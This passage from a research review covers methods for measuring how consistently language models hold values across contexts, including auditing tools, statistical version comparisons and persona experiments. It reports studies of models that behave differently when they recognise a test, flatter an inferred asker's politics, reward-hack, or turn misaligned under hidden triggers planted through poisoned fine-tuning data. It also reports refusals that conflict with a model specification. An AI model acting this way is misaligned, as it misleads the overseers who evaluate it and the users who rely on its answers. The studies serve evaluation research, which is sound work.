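*AdAEM* (ICLR 2026) generates questions instead of contexts. Many value tests ask about principles that almost every assistant endorses, such as fairness, so all models get similar profiles. AdAEM addresses this by looking for questions that make models disagree, whereas GETA, in the previous section, generates items to measure each model's conformity precisely.

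Let pᵢ be the distribution of values that model *i* expresses when it answers question *x*, and let *q* be the distribution of values in the question's own wording. AdAEM looks for the question that maximizes

JSD(p₁, …, p_K) + (β/K) × Σ JS(q, pᵢ)

where K is the number of models and β is the weight of the second term. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far a group of distributions lies from its average p̄:

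JSD(p₁, …, p_K) = Σ αᵢ Σ pᵢ(v) log₂(pᵢ(v) / p̄(v))

The inner sum runs over the values *v*, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Suppose one model appeals to universalism 80% of the time and power 20%, and another does the reverse. The average is 50% for each value, and the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits. It would be zero if the two models had the same percentages and 1 bit if they never appealed to the same value.

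The second term rewards questions that express different values from their answers. Without it, a question about defending tradition could produce answers that emphasize tradition merely because the models echo the wording. AdAEM's formula for the practical score subtracts this difference instead of adding it, which would reward echoing. This may be a notation error, but anyone who reuses the formula should check the sign.

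AdAEM alternates between two steps. In the first, the models generate opinions on a fixed question, and the method favours opinions that fit the topic, clearly express a value, and differ from those of the other models. In the second, the opinions stay fixed, and a language model rewrites the question so that it still elicits them but is less likely to elicit the same opinions from every model. The steps repeat as long as the score keeps improving enough.

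A bandit method decides which topic to develop next. It picks the topic with the highest

Qᵢ + √(2 ln B / Cᵢ)

where Qᵢ is the average score of the questions on topic *i* so far, Cᵢ is the number of times the search has chosen it, and B is the total number of rounds. The square root gives neglected topics a bonus. Four cheaper models help refine the questions, and a panel of nine, which adds stronger models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provides the final scores.

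The search started from 1,535 general topics and produced 12,310 questions that refer to 106 countries. Sixteen models answered each question with a stance and three reasons. GPT-4o marked which of the ten Schwartz values each reason expresses, regardless of whether the model was for or against the proposal. A rating algorithm converted these labels into each model's win rate against the others on each value.

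To check validity, the researchers told o3-mini to reflect one value at a time. The win rate on the named value rose from 76% to 99% on average, and on opposing values it fell from 76% to 41%. On neighbouring values it rose from 76% to 85%, as Schwartz's theory predicts. This is a good use for a prompt that dictates a value, since it shows the test can detect a large change in the expected direction. It doesn't show that a model's usual profile predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The only evidence for that is a small probe of two models with new questions.

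The results were also consistent when the questions were split at random into five parts, with a reliability coefficient of 0.90. In a small check, two graduate students compared 50 of the new questions with the general ones they came from. On a three-point scale, they rated the new questions more controversial on average (2.47, up from 1.88) and slightly more reasonable (2.85, up from 2.67).

### Changing the objective for one model

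AdAEM's score measures disagreement between models, so a high score doesn't show whether each model is consistent. Two models can disagree on a question while each gives the same answer in every context. If all models shift in the same way when a customer becomes impatient, the score stays low although each is inconsistent. Such shared shifts are plausible, because Bućan and colleagues found that a strong persona changed models' answers mostly on the same statements.

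To look for inconsistency, the researcher keeps one model and compares its answers in different contexts. With a baseline c₀ and a fixed set of I statements, the generator looks for the context *c* that maximizes

(1/I) × Σ JSD(p(v | c₀, i), p(v | c, i))

Here p(v | c, i) is the distribution of the model's answers to statement *i* in context *c*. Calculating the divergence for each statement before averaging prevents shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out. A researcher who cares only about movement in one direction, such as towards dishonesty, can use the difference between average scores instead.

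Measured divergence can also arise by chance. If a model answers yes half the time in both contexts and the company collects five answers in each, the true divergence is zero, but the measured divergence averages about 0.09 bits. A generator that receives these raw scores will produce some contexts that imitate ones that scored high by chance, so the highest-scoring contexts need to be retested with new answers before anyone reports them.

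AdAEM's second term also needs to change. It could compare the answers with the values in the context instead of those in the question, so that a persona devoted to power scores low when it produces answers that favor power. However, the term would then reward contexts that provoke the model into the opposite view. Filtering out contexts that state the tested value is simpler and avoids this side effect.

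### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated all their prompts in one pass and selected from them afterwards. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, one of three models wrote a request that forces an assistant to trade one value against the other. In one example, a user needs a paragraph without caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

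The generators also wrote two slanted versions of each request, in which the user clearly favours one of the values. Removing refusals and incomplete texts left more than 410,000 requests. A subset of 300,000 was varied enough that even its most similar requests led to different behaviour.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Asking a grader directly for a number tends to give unreliable scores, so Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then scored each real answer by matching it to this range. The study calculates the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and uses the larger one as the measure of disagreement over the request. If six models score 5 and six score 2 on one value, the standard deviation for that value is 1.5,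 the study's threshold for high disagreement.

At least two models diverged on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged markedly on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates by selecting requests far apart in meaning and prioritizing those with high disagreement, which left 43,960. A context generator needs a similar step, because it can otherwise fill its list with variants of one successful idea. AdAEM rejects new questions that are too similar to old ones, but its search still concentrates on fewer topics the longer it runs.

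The study connects disagreement to OpenAI's published model specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Three graders from different companies judged answers from five OpenAI models against the specification. The table counts an answer as flagged if at least two graders considered it a violation or an ambiguous case.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
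|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When all five models fail despite giving very different answers, the specification may be at fault. For some requests that could serve either research or harm, answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the highest disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

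The relative increase is large, but the percentages depend heavily on the graders. Pairs of graders agreed on only 68 to 77% of answers, and if one grader's objection is enough to flag an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Low disagreement between models also doesn't prove that they comply with the specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which seems to conflict with the specification's rule about presenting any point of view.

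Automatic generation also leaves gaps. Safety measures in the generator models blocked many requests on dangerous topics, so real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented in the data. A generated set of contexts is limited to what the generator can write and its safety measures allow, much as a grid is limited to what its designer listed. Using several generators helps, and Zhang and colleagues found that their three models differed in style and in the topics they wrote about most often.

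### Do the generated conflicts predict behaviour?

The 43,960 requests contain enough comparisons to rank each model's values. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim gave every value a strength. The probability that a model favours one value over another follows the same formula as in PromptEval, with the second value's strength in place of the question's difficulty. Another term accounts for requests whose wording favours one side. To test the rankings, the project fitted them on 90% of the data and predicted which value would win in the remaining 10%, repeating this for 50 random splits. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. A single ranking therefore explains little of which values o3 and o4-mini favour from one request to the next.

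The project then checked whether the rankings hold in longer conversations, using the four models with the most predictable choices. An automated auditor talked with each model about situations that involved one of 20 pairs of values, and a grader rated how strongly the model embodied each value. Within each model, the value that ranked higher tended to score higher in conversation. The rankings were less reliable for comparing models. They predicted which of two models would lean further towards a value for some pairs of models but not for others.

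The larger the gap between two values in a model's ranking, the more often the model should favour the higher one. Grok-4 ranks "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 7.10 units, so it should favour dramatic craft in 99.9% of conflicts. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap is 1.73 units, which predicts 85%, and its results in conversation were less clear. The test used pairs for which the rankings predicted strong preferences, so it probably overstates how well the rankings work for an average pair.

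The rankings were little help in predicting refusals. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values did not make the models more willing to answer overall. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* concludes that the rankings sometimes predict behaviour, but not consistently. Researchers who find a shift in single answers should therefore test it again in longer conversations before relying on it.

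### Searching through conversations

The automated auditor in that check was Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation and what to look for. An auditor model then simulates the user and any software tools, and the target model responds. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier turn and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcripts.

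An audit of this kind searches a tree of possible conversations, where each branch begins with a different message from the auditor. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) replaced Petri's search with beam search, which keeps several conversations going at once. In each turn, the auditor wrote two possible messages for each of four conversations, the target answered all eight, and the search continued with the four most promising conversations. Twelve turns required 96 answers from the target.

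To decide which conversations are promising, they estimate their "value", which in this context means the grade a conversation is likely to lead to and has nothing to do with moral values. Let r(t) be the judge's grade at turn *t*, from 0 (no sign of the behaviour) to 1. The value of a turn in a past conversation is

V(t) = r(t) + 0.9 × V(t+1)

If three successive turns receive grades of 0, 0 and 0.8, their values are 0.65, 0.72 and 0.8. The first turn gets credit for leading to the behaviour, even though the behaviour had not yet appeared. When a turn has several continuations, the formula uses either their average value or the highest.

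A value probe predicts V from the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, so running it takes almost no compute. Ranking the same conversations with a strong judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, took 288 extra calls per audit.

Jao and Lampinen tested the method on 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They ran ten audits for each behaviour and model size, and recorded the highest grade in each audit. They compared the results with those of Petri audits that used the same number of tokens.

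| Gain over Petri in highest grade | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, random choice of conversations | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Beam search, choice by value probe | 0.30–0.34 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.22–0.24 |

Overall, the highest grades rose by about 50%. Well over half of this gain came from continuing several conversations at once, even when the search chose among them at random. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10 and did about as well as the judge model. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface, and so can't see its activations, can therefore still get most of the benefit.

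Probes trained on conversations with the smallest Gemma 3 model also worked on larger models. On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, they worked as well as probes trained on those models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached an average highest grade of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. This transfer is useful for testing well-behaved models, which produce few examples of the unwanted behaviour for training probes. Jao and Lampinen tested only Gemma models.

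The highest grade partly reflects luck, as in any search for extremes, and doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations lead to such behaviour. The study also graded behaviours, not answers to fixed value questions.

A value sweep could use the same search but grade each turn by how much the model's answers differ from the baseline. After each turn, a script would make 20 copies of the conversation and ask the model about a different one of the company's 20 statements in each. The original conversation would continue without the statements, so they couldn't influence later turns. Grading 96 turns this way takes 1,920 extra calls per audit. Testing five statements during the search and all 20 on the finalists would reduce that to about 500. The auditor also needs a rule against arguing for one side. Otherwise the search will mostly find successful persuasion, which belongs in a separate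 level of the conversation-history factor.

### Keeping the contexts realistic

If a generated context looks artificial, the target model may recognise the test and behave more cautiously than it would with a real customer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Some clues are part of the scenario, such as access to sensitive information, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others come from careless simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results.

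Petri 2.0 reduces the second kind with a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if one looks implausible. The developers also revised the seed instructions by hand, for example by adding concrete names and background. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. The classifier alone cut it by 37% and the new seeds alone by 22%. These figures count only the suspicions that models voiced, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unvoiced ones.

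More realism can also hide the effect a researcher is looking for. Several models took less unprompted initiative after the changes, apparently because some of them missed the opportunity, which the revised scenarios placed later and surrounded with routine material. Likewise, a company that buries the monthly sales target in a long system prompt could mistake a model's failure to notice the target for a firm commitment to honesty. Asking the model afterwards what its sales target was, in a copy of the conversation, would show whether it had noticed.

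Real material improves the realism of generated contexts more than better invented material does. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it is to distinguish Petri transcripts from real use in audits for reward hacking, where a model games a task's success criterion instead of doing the task. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* combined repeated criticism of the auditor's drafts with DISH, a method that runs the audit inside real software for coding agents. The combination tripled the realism score and substantially reduced the model's spontaneous remarks about being tested.

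The current version, Petri 3.0, offers this approach as an add-on called Dish. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, it also separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently, and works with Bloom, a tool for examining one behaviour in depth. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic passed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit specialising in AI evaluation, in May 2026.

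The company's own system prompts and customer conversations are the most realistic starting material for a value sweep. The generator can start with one of these and change one detail at a time, such as adding the monthly target. The resulting contexts stay close to real use, and if the honesty score falls, the company knows which detail to test again.

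## How can a sweep show that two versions of a model differ only in some contexts?

Developers often retrain a model after its release, so a company that has swept one version wants to know whether the results hold for the next. Retraining could make the model less honest as a sales agent and slightly more honest everywhere else. The company has to compare the two versions context by context to find a change like this.

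### Pairing the two versions

In a paired design, both versions answer the same items in the same contexts, with the same temperature, reasoning setting, number of replicates and grader. The shift in context *c* is the difference between their average scores:

d(c) = m_new(c) − m_old(c)

The average shift is D = Σ w(c) d(c), with the same weights as before. The version-by-context interaction is what the average leaves over in each context, d(c) − D. It is zero everywhere if training shifted all contexts equally. (The interaction between context and model that Bućan and colleagues measured among seven commercial models has the same form.)

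Pairing also makes the average shift more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between two models A and B that answer the same *n* questions:

Var(difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

The covariance term is zero when each model answers a separate sample of questions. In the earlier plan with 60 contexts and 100 items, each version's average has a standard error of 0.026, so the difference between versions has a standard error of about 0.036 if their samples are drawn separately. If both versions answer the same sample and react identically to every context and item, the only remaining error comes from randomness in their answers, and the standard error falls to 0.006. Real versions react differently to some contexts, so the reduction is smaller. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the error further, and *Measuring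 all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller.

The company should also compare the old version with itself, because even two runs of an unchanged model differ somewhat. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this null test on 40 model configurations. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between two runs excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. However, results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. A company that can't control the server should at least alternate its calls between the two versions.

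### An average shift of zero

Suppose the value score is again the share of statements on which the model puts the sale ahead of honesty, and the company tests 300 equally weighted contexts. The new version scores 0.27 higher in 30 of them and 0.03 lower in the other 270. The average shift is

D = 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × (−0.03) = 0

A comparison of averages therefore shows no change, however many calls the company makes.

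Changes in single answers can cancel out in the same way. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks successive revisions of a prompt, in which newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. It measures both the net difference and churn, which is how much the answers change. In a value sweep, some churn happens by chance, and the null test shows how much to expect without retraining.

Detecting the shift of 0.27 in one context that the company has named in advance doesn't take many calls. With scores near 0.5, the number of answers needed from each version is

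n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.27² ≈ 54

Here 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power). Detecting the 0.03 shift would take almost 4,400 answers per version.

### Testing 300 contexts at once

If the company doesn't know which contexts might differ, it could collect 54 answers per version in each of the 300 contexts, which takes 32,400 calls, and test each context separately at the 5% level. If nothing had changed, these tests would produce about 15 false alarms.

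A stricter threshold removes most false alarms but misses more real changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less severe and limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported contexts:

1. Sort the 300 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with 0.05 × k/300.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and report the first *k* contexts.

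The table shows the expected results if 30 contexts shifted by 0.27 and the other 270 did not change at all.

| Rule | Real changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each context at 5% | 24 of 30 | 13.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 12 of 30 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5 of 30 | 0.05 |

With about 95 answers per version in each context, Benjamini–Hochberg would also find 24 of the 30, assuming the tests are independent. The company still needs confirmation runs before it relies on the size of the reported shifts.

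A single test for the interaction costs less, because it asks only whether the shifts vary more than chance allows:

Q = Σ (d(c) − D)² / v(c)

Here D is the precision-weighted average of the measured shifts, and v(c) is the chance variance of the measured shift in context *c*. If all contexts shifted equally, Q would average 299, one less than the number of contexts, and exceed about 340 only 5% of the time. In the example, 14 answers per version in each context, or 8,400 calls in total, are enough for 80% power. The test doesn't identify which contexts changed, so finding them after a significant result takes a second round.

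If the change depends on a factor such as persona, the company can test the interaction between version and that factor instead of treating all 300 contexts as unrelated. It then has far fewer unknowns to estimate from the same data.

Partial pooling helps with estimating the size of each shift. It pulls every measured shift towards the average, and pulls harder when the measurement is noisy:

estimate(c) = D + (τ² / (τ² + v)) × (d(c) − D)

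where τ² is the variance of the true shifts. In the example τ² is 0.0081, and 54 answers per version give a *v* of 0.0093, so a measured shift of 0.27 shrinks to 0.13. That is much too low for the 30 contexts that really changed. The formula suits shifts that follow a bell curve, and here most are tiny while a few are large. If all 30 contexts share the sales-agent persona, pooling them towards the average for that persona avoids the problem.

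### Contexts that nobody thought to test

These tests cover only the contexts in the sweep, and retraining can change how a model behaves in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to ordinary questions such as how to make a quick buck. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. For a bored user on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned, compared with none for a bored user on a road trip.

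In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Few people designing a study of values would think to include that format.

A sweep can miss a difference because it leaves out an ordinary setting, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave 1.2 percentage points fewer acceptable answers about self-interest than the version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it gave 30.4 points fewer. The company's retrained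 model could likewise pass in one mode and fail in the other.

A company can prepare for unforeseen changes by dividing its contexts into two parts. The first is a fixed core of contexts that every version receives in exactly the same form. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen test suite of this kind whenever the model version or the prompt templates change. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit.

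The core keeps results comparable over many versions, but it covers only contexts that somebody has already thought of, and developers may end up training the model to do well on it. The second part is therefore a new sample of contexts each round. The company can draw some at random from recent customer conversations to estimate how common shifts are. Others can use topics and formats from the new training data, since Dubiński and colleagues found their triggers there. The company should report results from these targeted contexts separately from the random ones.

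Both versions have to answer the fresh sample, so the company needs access to the old version. If the provider is about to withdraw it, the company can sample a reserve of contexts beforehand, record the old version's answers, and leave the reserve unused until the next version arrives. The reserve can't include cues from training data that doesn't exist yet.

New questions are useful for the same reason. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score did not change although two kinds seemed to worsen. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two. The fall in self-interest was 12 points on the new questions, compared with about 18 in the preliminary run. This shrinkage is expected when a dimension is chosen for its large effect.

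*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which both versions answer the same group of related prompts. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the versions differ. Another then tries to use that description to tell which version gave which answer, on prompts the first was not shown. The method keeps only descriptions that pass this test after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which controls the false-discovery rate at 5%.

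| Change to the model | Differences confirmed in 135 contexts about personality and values | Differences confirmed in 50 contexts with sentences to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. A company that used only the personality and values prompts would have found no side effects, but the sentence completions showed that the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate. The fact edits barely changed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the personality questions. The longer answers did change, partly because the edited model kept bringing up Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, Albania's capital.

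### Do persona effects survive retraining?

If personas affect the new version of a model as they did the old one, a company could reuse its earlier measurements. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being one model before and after training as an assistant. The prompts varied 57 persona attributes, such as age, religion or tolerance for risk, one at a time, and each question offered two answers, A and B.

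A persona effect is the change in ln(p(A)/p(B)) when one attribute changes. If *x* is the effect before training and *y* the effect after, then y − x is the version-by-persona interaction in log-odds. The simplest prediction is shared scaling,

y = g × x

with one multiplier *g* for every attribute. The alternative fits a separate multiplier for each attribute in each of three types of question, which makes 171. Zhou and colleagues fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones, so a richer formula could not win merely by fitting noise.

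Training changed persona effects unevenly. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations, but the effects of gender shrank in all three types of question. Separate multipliers reduced the squared prediction error by 8% for OLMo-3 and 6% for Qwen2.5. For the other five models, the improvement was not significant after correction for seven comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues could compare two kinds of training in three of the model families, because the intermediate stages of those models are public. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table shows how much of the squared error from predicting "no change" remains after shared scaling.

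| Model | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

DPO mostly strengthened or weakened persona effects together, while SFT changed their pattern. The contrast is clearest for OLMo-3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts overall. Testing a few personas may therefore predict the rest fairly well after a step like DPO, but the company should retest them all after a step like SFT.

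The multipliers did not transfer well between models. Each test applied the pattern from one of the seven pairs to another, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of the 42 possible transfers, the pattern predicted worse than shared scaling, significantly worse in 29. With a second adjustable parameter, no transfer did significantly worse than shared scaling, but none did significantly better.

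How well the multipliers transferred between prompts depended on what changed. When the prompt was reworded, newly fitted multipliers beat reused ones in all six pairs tested. When only the worked examples changed, the reused pattern still improved on shared scaling in four of the six. The old and new multipliers had misleadingly high similarity scores of 0.97 to 0.99, which fell to 0.15 to 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average multiplier.

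Old results were most useful when new data were scarce. With eight questions per attribute, reusing the old pattern with two adjustable parameters usually beat a partly pooled update, but with 64 questions the update was better in all 12 settings. Asking 64 questions per attribute took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of versions. Updates that pulled the multipliers towards the old pattern were not consistently better or worse than those that pulled them towards a single shared value.

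The study used forced choices and small models, so its percentages may not apply to long answers from frontier models. It also shows that the effect of a one-line persona poorly predicts the effect of a detailed one. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait into a full profile, its effect in the untrained models was only 2 to 10% as large as when the trait was used alone.

### Consistency across items is a different measure

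*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also compared models before and after assistant training, and found that training made their political positions more consistent. The researchers gave both versions of three models 46 policy questions from a large American election survey. Each version answered every question five times in each of two option orders, and the researchers used the most common answer. They scored conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1, then calculated the variance across questions.

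| Model | Variance before training | Variance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The median voter in the survey had a variance of 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61, so training moved the models from a mix of positions to something close to one party's positions.

Because answers are scored +1 or −1, this variance depends only on the share *p* of conservative answers and equals 4p(1 − p). Llama's share fell from 26% to 17%, which accounts for the whole drop in variance from 0.77 to 0.57. The greater consistency is therefore the same finding as the models' shift to the left on these items.

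It also does not show whether the answers became steadier across contexts. A model could take the liberal side on every question in English and the conservative side on every question in Spanish. Its variance over the items would be zero in both languages, although its value consistency would be very poor. To test steadiness across contexts, a researcher would ask both versions the 46 questions under several personas and in several languages, then compare how much each version's score changes.

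Such a comparison also requires both versions to respond to what the answer options say. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded Mistral Nemo because its untrained version always chose the first option, supporting every policy when "Support" came first and opposing every policy when "Oppose" did. If they had used only one option order, the difference between the untrained and trained versions would have looked like a change in values.

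## When does an inconsistent answer show inconsistent values?

Suppose the company's sweep confirms that the model puts the sale ahead of honesty 60% of the time as a sales agent in Spanish and 20% of the time in every other context. The model may give honesty less weight in that context, or the shift may come from how the company asked the questions, graded the answers or counted the results. The cause affects whether real customers will see the same shift and what would fix it.

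### Seven explanations and their controls

Under most of the rival explanations, the shift should grow or shrink when some other factor changes, so the company can test them by adding that factor to the design.

| Explanation of the shift | Control to add | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts on different values in that context | The same conflict as a rating, a free-text answer and an action | The shift appears in all three and survives the controls below |
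| It plays the role it was given | Ask for the role's answer or for the model's own advice | The shift appears only in the role's answer |
| It adapts to whoever seems to be asking | No stated identity, a neutral one, and one on each side | The score follows the asker's side |
| It recognises a test | A notice that this is a test, or none; familiar or invented content | The shift changes with the notice or the content |
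| The question format pushes it | Forced choice, choice with "it depends", free text | The shift appears in only one format |
| The grader errs | A second grader and some human ratings of the same answers | The size of the shift depends on the grader |
| Refusals change which answers count | Refusals as a separate outcome | The shift disappears under some way of counting refusals |

Several explanations can be partly right. Suppose that in free text the rate for the Spanish sales agent falls to 45%, while the other contexts stay at 20%. The shift is then 25 points instead of 40, so the forced choice accounts for 15 points. This 15-point difference is an interaction between context and format, and it takes more data to estimate than the shift. With 100 answers in each of the four cells, its standard error is 9 points, so it could be due to chance. With 400 answers per cell, the standard error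 is 4.5 points.

### Playing a role or pleasing the asker

A strong persona can determine a model's answer by itself. In one test in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a scripted character asked the model for a burdensome favour, sometimes after doing the model a favour. The model always complied when given an agreeable persona and almost never did when given a disagreeable one, whether or not the character had helped it first, so the test measured obedience to the persona and could not measure reciprocity.

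Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on who interviews them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the same effect in April 2026. They used the Political Compass Test, a shorter political quiz and 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They then repeated the test, the quiz and the 500 most partisan survey questions under six conditions that differed only in an opening sentence about the asker. They collected 30,990 responses in all.

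| Opening sentence | Survey questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher studying language models | Within 5 points of no opening |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" | 85–93% |
| The same sentence with "conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The conservative opening lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The average shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by Wasserstein distance, although the models had less room to move left. Chance explains little of this, since extra replicates of the same prompt usually gave the same answer. The researcher condition also shows that an opening sentence alone isn't enough to cause the shift.

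Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the ordinary prompt already suggests a left-leaning asker. On 30 of the questions, they asked each model which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no opening, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. But a model may assume that people want the answer it considers correct. When asked to describe the person behind the ordinary prompt, the models usually named a researcher or pollster, and rated that person's politics 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint.

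The conservative sentence could also work as an instruction to give a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains everything, because models that started further left moved further right, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weak because there are only six models, and one that starts further left has further to go to reach a conservative answer, whether it is pleasing the asker or following an instruction. A better control would mention the asker's politics in passing and cross this with two requests, one for the model's own view and one for an answer the asker would give.

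Another control is to tell the same conflict from both sides, which can reveal inconsistencies that reordering the options misses. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the model's own judgements as the reward. The trained model's choices were stable when the options were reordered, but on a separate test it still sided with whoever was narrating in both versions 44% of the time.

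### Recognising the test

Published descriptions of famous experiments include the expected results, so a model can reproduce an effect by copying what participants are supposed to do. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026) can separate such copying from ordinary behaviour because its 12-cell design crosses three factors: whether the experiment is named, whether its content is familiar or invented, and persona. The released data contain 41,904 trials. The table gives the size of four effects in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no persona; zero means no effect.

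| Effect | Familiar, not named | Familiar, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: repeating a group's wrong answer | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing: preferring the safe option more for gains than for losses | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring: moving an estimate towards a suggested number | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
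| Sunk cost: continuing a failing project because of past spending | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conforming responses, the model even gave the correct answer before the group's. Anchoring instead depended on whether the model had learned the relevant fact. If it had, the suggested number did not affect its answer, but when the quantity was invented, its answer nearly matched the suggestion. Copying may be reasonable in that case, since the prompt contained no other information.

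Two models can also show the same effect for different reasons. With the experiment named and an agreeable persona, Llama-3.3-70B conformed in 46% of the familiar trials but only 4% of the invented ones, which suggests that it was recalling the textbook case. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% and 86%, respectively. The evidence is narrow because only the conformity test used more than one model. Naming an experiment may also act as an instruction. Using a wrong name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, would help to separate this from recall, but the study did not include this test.

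*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measures how telling models they are being tested affects their answers to a question about values. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five features of the war, such as its chance of success and the number of civilian victims, were each set to low or high, giving 32 scenarios. Every model rated each scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for 12,800 judgements in total.

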